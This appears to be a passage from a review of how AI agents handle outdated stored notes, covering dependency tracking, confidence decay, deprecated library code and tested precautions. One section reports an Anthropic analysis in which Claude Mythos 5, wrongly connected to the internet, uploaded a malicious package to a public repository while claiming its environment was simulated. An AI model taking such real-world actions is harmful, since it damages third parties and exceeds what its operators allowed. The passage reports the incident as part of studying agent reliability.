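One outdated note can also make other notes wrong. Suppose an agent notes that Hotel X has rooms on 10 January, so it recommends the hotel and builds a travel plan around the recommendation. If the hotel sells out and the agent corrects only the first note, the recommendation and the plan remain in its memory.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, record which notes depend on which. When new evidence replaces a note, their system marks the old note as superseded and follows the links to the notes that depend on it. In the hotel example, it marks the recommendation as needing verification and keeps the plan only as history. An unrelated note about the same hotel stays active, although a method that matches notes by similar wording might have discarded it.

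The system was tested on 100 cases with three questions each: one about the present, one with an outdated premise and one about the past. It answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. It needed 400 extra calls to a language model, 300 of them to check each question for an outdated premise, while the alternative needed 100.

Almost all the benefit came from this premise check. Without it, accuracy fell to 83%. When the researchers kept the check but stopped the system from following the links, errors rose only from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance. The links had little chance to help in this test, since each case had just six earlier notes and the prompt had room for five entries. People also supplied the links by hand, and the study doesn't show how well a real agent would work them out itself.

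A simpler system that overwrote old notes answered only 42% of the questions about the past, which is a good reason to mark notes as outdated instead of erasing them.

Which fix needs the least computation depends on what has gone wrong. When the agent has stored two versions of the same fact, showing their dates needs no extra model calls. But dates on the cycling note and the injury note don't show that one affects the other, so the agent also needs something like CUPMEM's check of related notes, which adds computation whenever new information arrives. PACMI's premise check instead adds computation to every question, which makes it a poor choice for an agent that answers many questions between updates. The study by Poikarayil and colleagues measures the harm from old versions but doesn't test a way to remove them.

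### Letting old notes fade

A system can also reduce its confidence in a note as the note gets older. Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes a system for long-running agents that uses the half-life formula

$$c_t = c_0 \times 2^{-t/h},$$

where $c_0$ is the confidence when the agent stored the fact, $t$ is its age and $h$ is the half-life. The default half-life is 30 days, so a fact stored with 90% confidence drops to 45% after 30 days and 22.5% after 60. This is the survival formula with the same rate of change for every fact.

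Using one rate is a serious problem when some facts are permanent. Suppose a melanoma patient's records from four years ago show a mutation in the BRAF gene, which affects the choice of treatment. The store also contains many recent blood pressure readings. The table shows the weight of each note under a 30-day half-life and under the curve fitted in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, which gives each type of fact its own shelf life $\tau$ and shape $\kappa$:

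$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\tau)^{\kappa}}.$$

| Note | Age | One 30-day half-life | Fitted shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic mutation | 4 years | practically 0% | 60% |
| Blood pressure reading | 1 week | 85% | 23% |
| Blood pressure reading | 30 days | 50% | 1% |

If every note has the same half-life, even a month-old reading ranks far above the mutation. If the software adds only the top few notes to the prompt, the mutation may be left out. The fitted curves, based on the shelf lives of 3,847 days and about 4 days given earlier, rank the mutation above the reading. They still reduce the mutation's weight too much, since it should hardly drop in four years.

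The fitted values come from simulated data with true shelf lives of 2,981 and 20 days, so the method got the order right but was quite far off for readings. The paper also compared how well different rules ranked current facts, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant results near the top. Ignoring age altogether scored 0.274, slightly better than separate shelf lives at 0.260 and far better than a single decay rate for everything at 0.015.

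Brady's report gives little evidence of how well decay works over time. The agent ran for 23 days, less than one half-life, so no fact stored during the run could lose more than about 41% of its confidence. Springdrift also keeps the more confident of two conflicting facts. If a fact is stored at 95% and its replacement arrives at 60% within the next 20 days, Springdrift keeps the old fact, even if it compares the decayed values.

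Trusting notes less as they age can't stop the governor loop either if rewriting a note resets its age. The age should count from the last time the agent checked the fact against an outside source.

### Code for an older library

Earlier tests showed that models often mix up versions of a software library when they write code. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether including the change in the prompt solves this. They took 270 real updates to Python libraries made after the models were trained and asked 11 models to write code with the new version.

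Models given only a short description of the update tried to use it in 74.64% of cases. Of those attempts, 42.55% ran, so roughly a third of all examples both used the update and worked. Adding the full documentation raised the share of attempts that ran to 66.36%. Asking the models to reason added about 11 points, and reviewing the finished code helped more than reasoning beforehand.

Outdated knowledge explained only some of the failures to use an update. In 16.4% of these failures the model used the old function, and in 42.1% it left the new one out. The test also used older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and CodeLlama. A current agent can run its code, read the error message and try again.

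An agent can't rely on error messages to reveal outdated code if the old function still works. Developers often mark a function as deprecated, meaning they plan to remove it, long before they do. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), a baseline model solved 30.49% of tasks when solutions using deprecated functions counted and 21.95% when they didn't. A memory-based method solved 74.39% and 45.12%, but about 39% of its working solutions relied on deprecated functions.

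An agent's stored notes can also lend support to an outdated claim. An agent might run an old library function successfully, note that it works, and reuse it in other programs. When the library removes the function, the note becomes false and all of those programs break at once. If the agent recorded the library version with the note, it would at least know when to check again.

### When an early conclusion shapes later evidence

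A mistaken belief can also persist through a single long task. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of security tests in which Claude models had broken into real systems. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while writing that its surroundings were simulated.

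Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognized the real internet by showing separate instances of it each tool output from the task on its own. Those instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the task, the model's written reasoning had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. In July, Anthropic had said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness.

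An agent that stores its own conclusions could face the same problem for months. As a safeguard, a fresh instance could judge new evidence without seeing those conclusions, but Anthropic used this method to study the incident, not to prevent one. This safeguard might not be enough. In reruns with stronger signs that the network was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the signs more often but was about as likely to continue. It abandoned its original route only after an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet.

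### Which precautions have been tested?

**An agent should record the date and source of every note.** Direct evidence supports this, at least in small models. When Hu and Ramachandran added the source and date to each item, accuracy rose from 41% to 95% for the largest model and from 49% to 79% for the smallest. Removing the outdated note before the model saw it worked even better, with 95% to 100% accuracy at every size. Models also followed the old text 23 to 39 points more often when the label identifying it as a note was removed.

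But the date has to show how old the evidence for the fact is. In the governor example, the first note should record that the name came from the model's weights, that the training data ran to September 2022, and that nobody has checked the name. Later summaries should keep that information. The agent could then see that the January 2023 article is newer than its evidence for Wolf. Nobody seems to have tested whether labels like this stop an agent from counting its own memory twice.

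**An agent should recheck its stored notes before it takes an irreversible action.** The look-up rule supports this, because if an error is 1,000 times as bad as having to run a search that always finds the answer, the agent should search unless it is at least 99.9% sure. But agents don't necessarily check the right note on their own. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, six notes from an earlier agent and let them check the sources of two of them. One note contained a warning that a type of discount had driven customers away and that nobody should use it again. This warning had been withdrawn in a later record.

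The models usually used their two checks on other things and checked that note's source only about a fifth of the time, and 77.3% of their decisions followed the outdated warning. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks on that source, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, so the models could use the correction once they saw it.

In real use, nobody knows in advance which note is outdated, so a more practical fix was a one-sentence instruction to prefer checking notes that limit an action the agent is considering. In a version with three such notes, this instruction raised the share of decisions that matched the current record by 89.3 points. Showing the date of the latest source record next to each note didn't clearly change which notes the models checked, so dating notes doesn't replace an instruction to recheck them. The study used business decisions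 with a clear answer in the archive and didn't test whether agents can recognize which of their actions are irreversible.

**An agent should retest its confidence after each model update.** The evidence for this is indirect. In StaleBench, replacing the model that managed the notes changed how well the same memory system worked. With LangMem, the larger of two models merged old and new versions into long histories, and 61.3% of answers were right, compared with 83.3% for the smaller model. Updating the memory software can also matter. A newer release of Mem0 dropped the step that decided whether to update an old note, and right answers fell from 72.0% to 62.7%.

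A long series of weight edits can damage a model's judgement of documents while barely changing its scores on ordinary tests. A useful retest would therefore include questions where an old note conflicts with a current source, and questions about facts that have changed since the last test. If the agent searches only when its confidence falls below a threshold, the developer should also set that threshold again, because 80% confidence from the new model may not mean what it meant from the old one. None of these studies tested whether a routine like this prevents mistakes over months of use.
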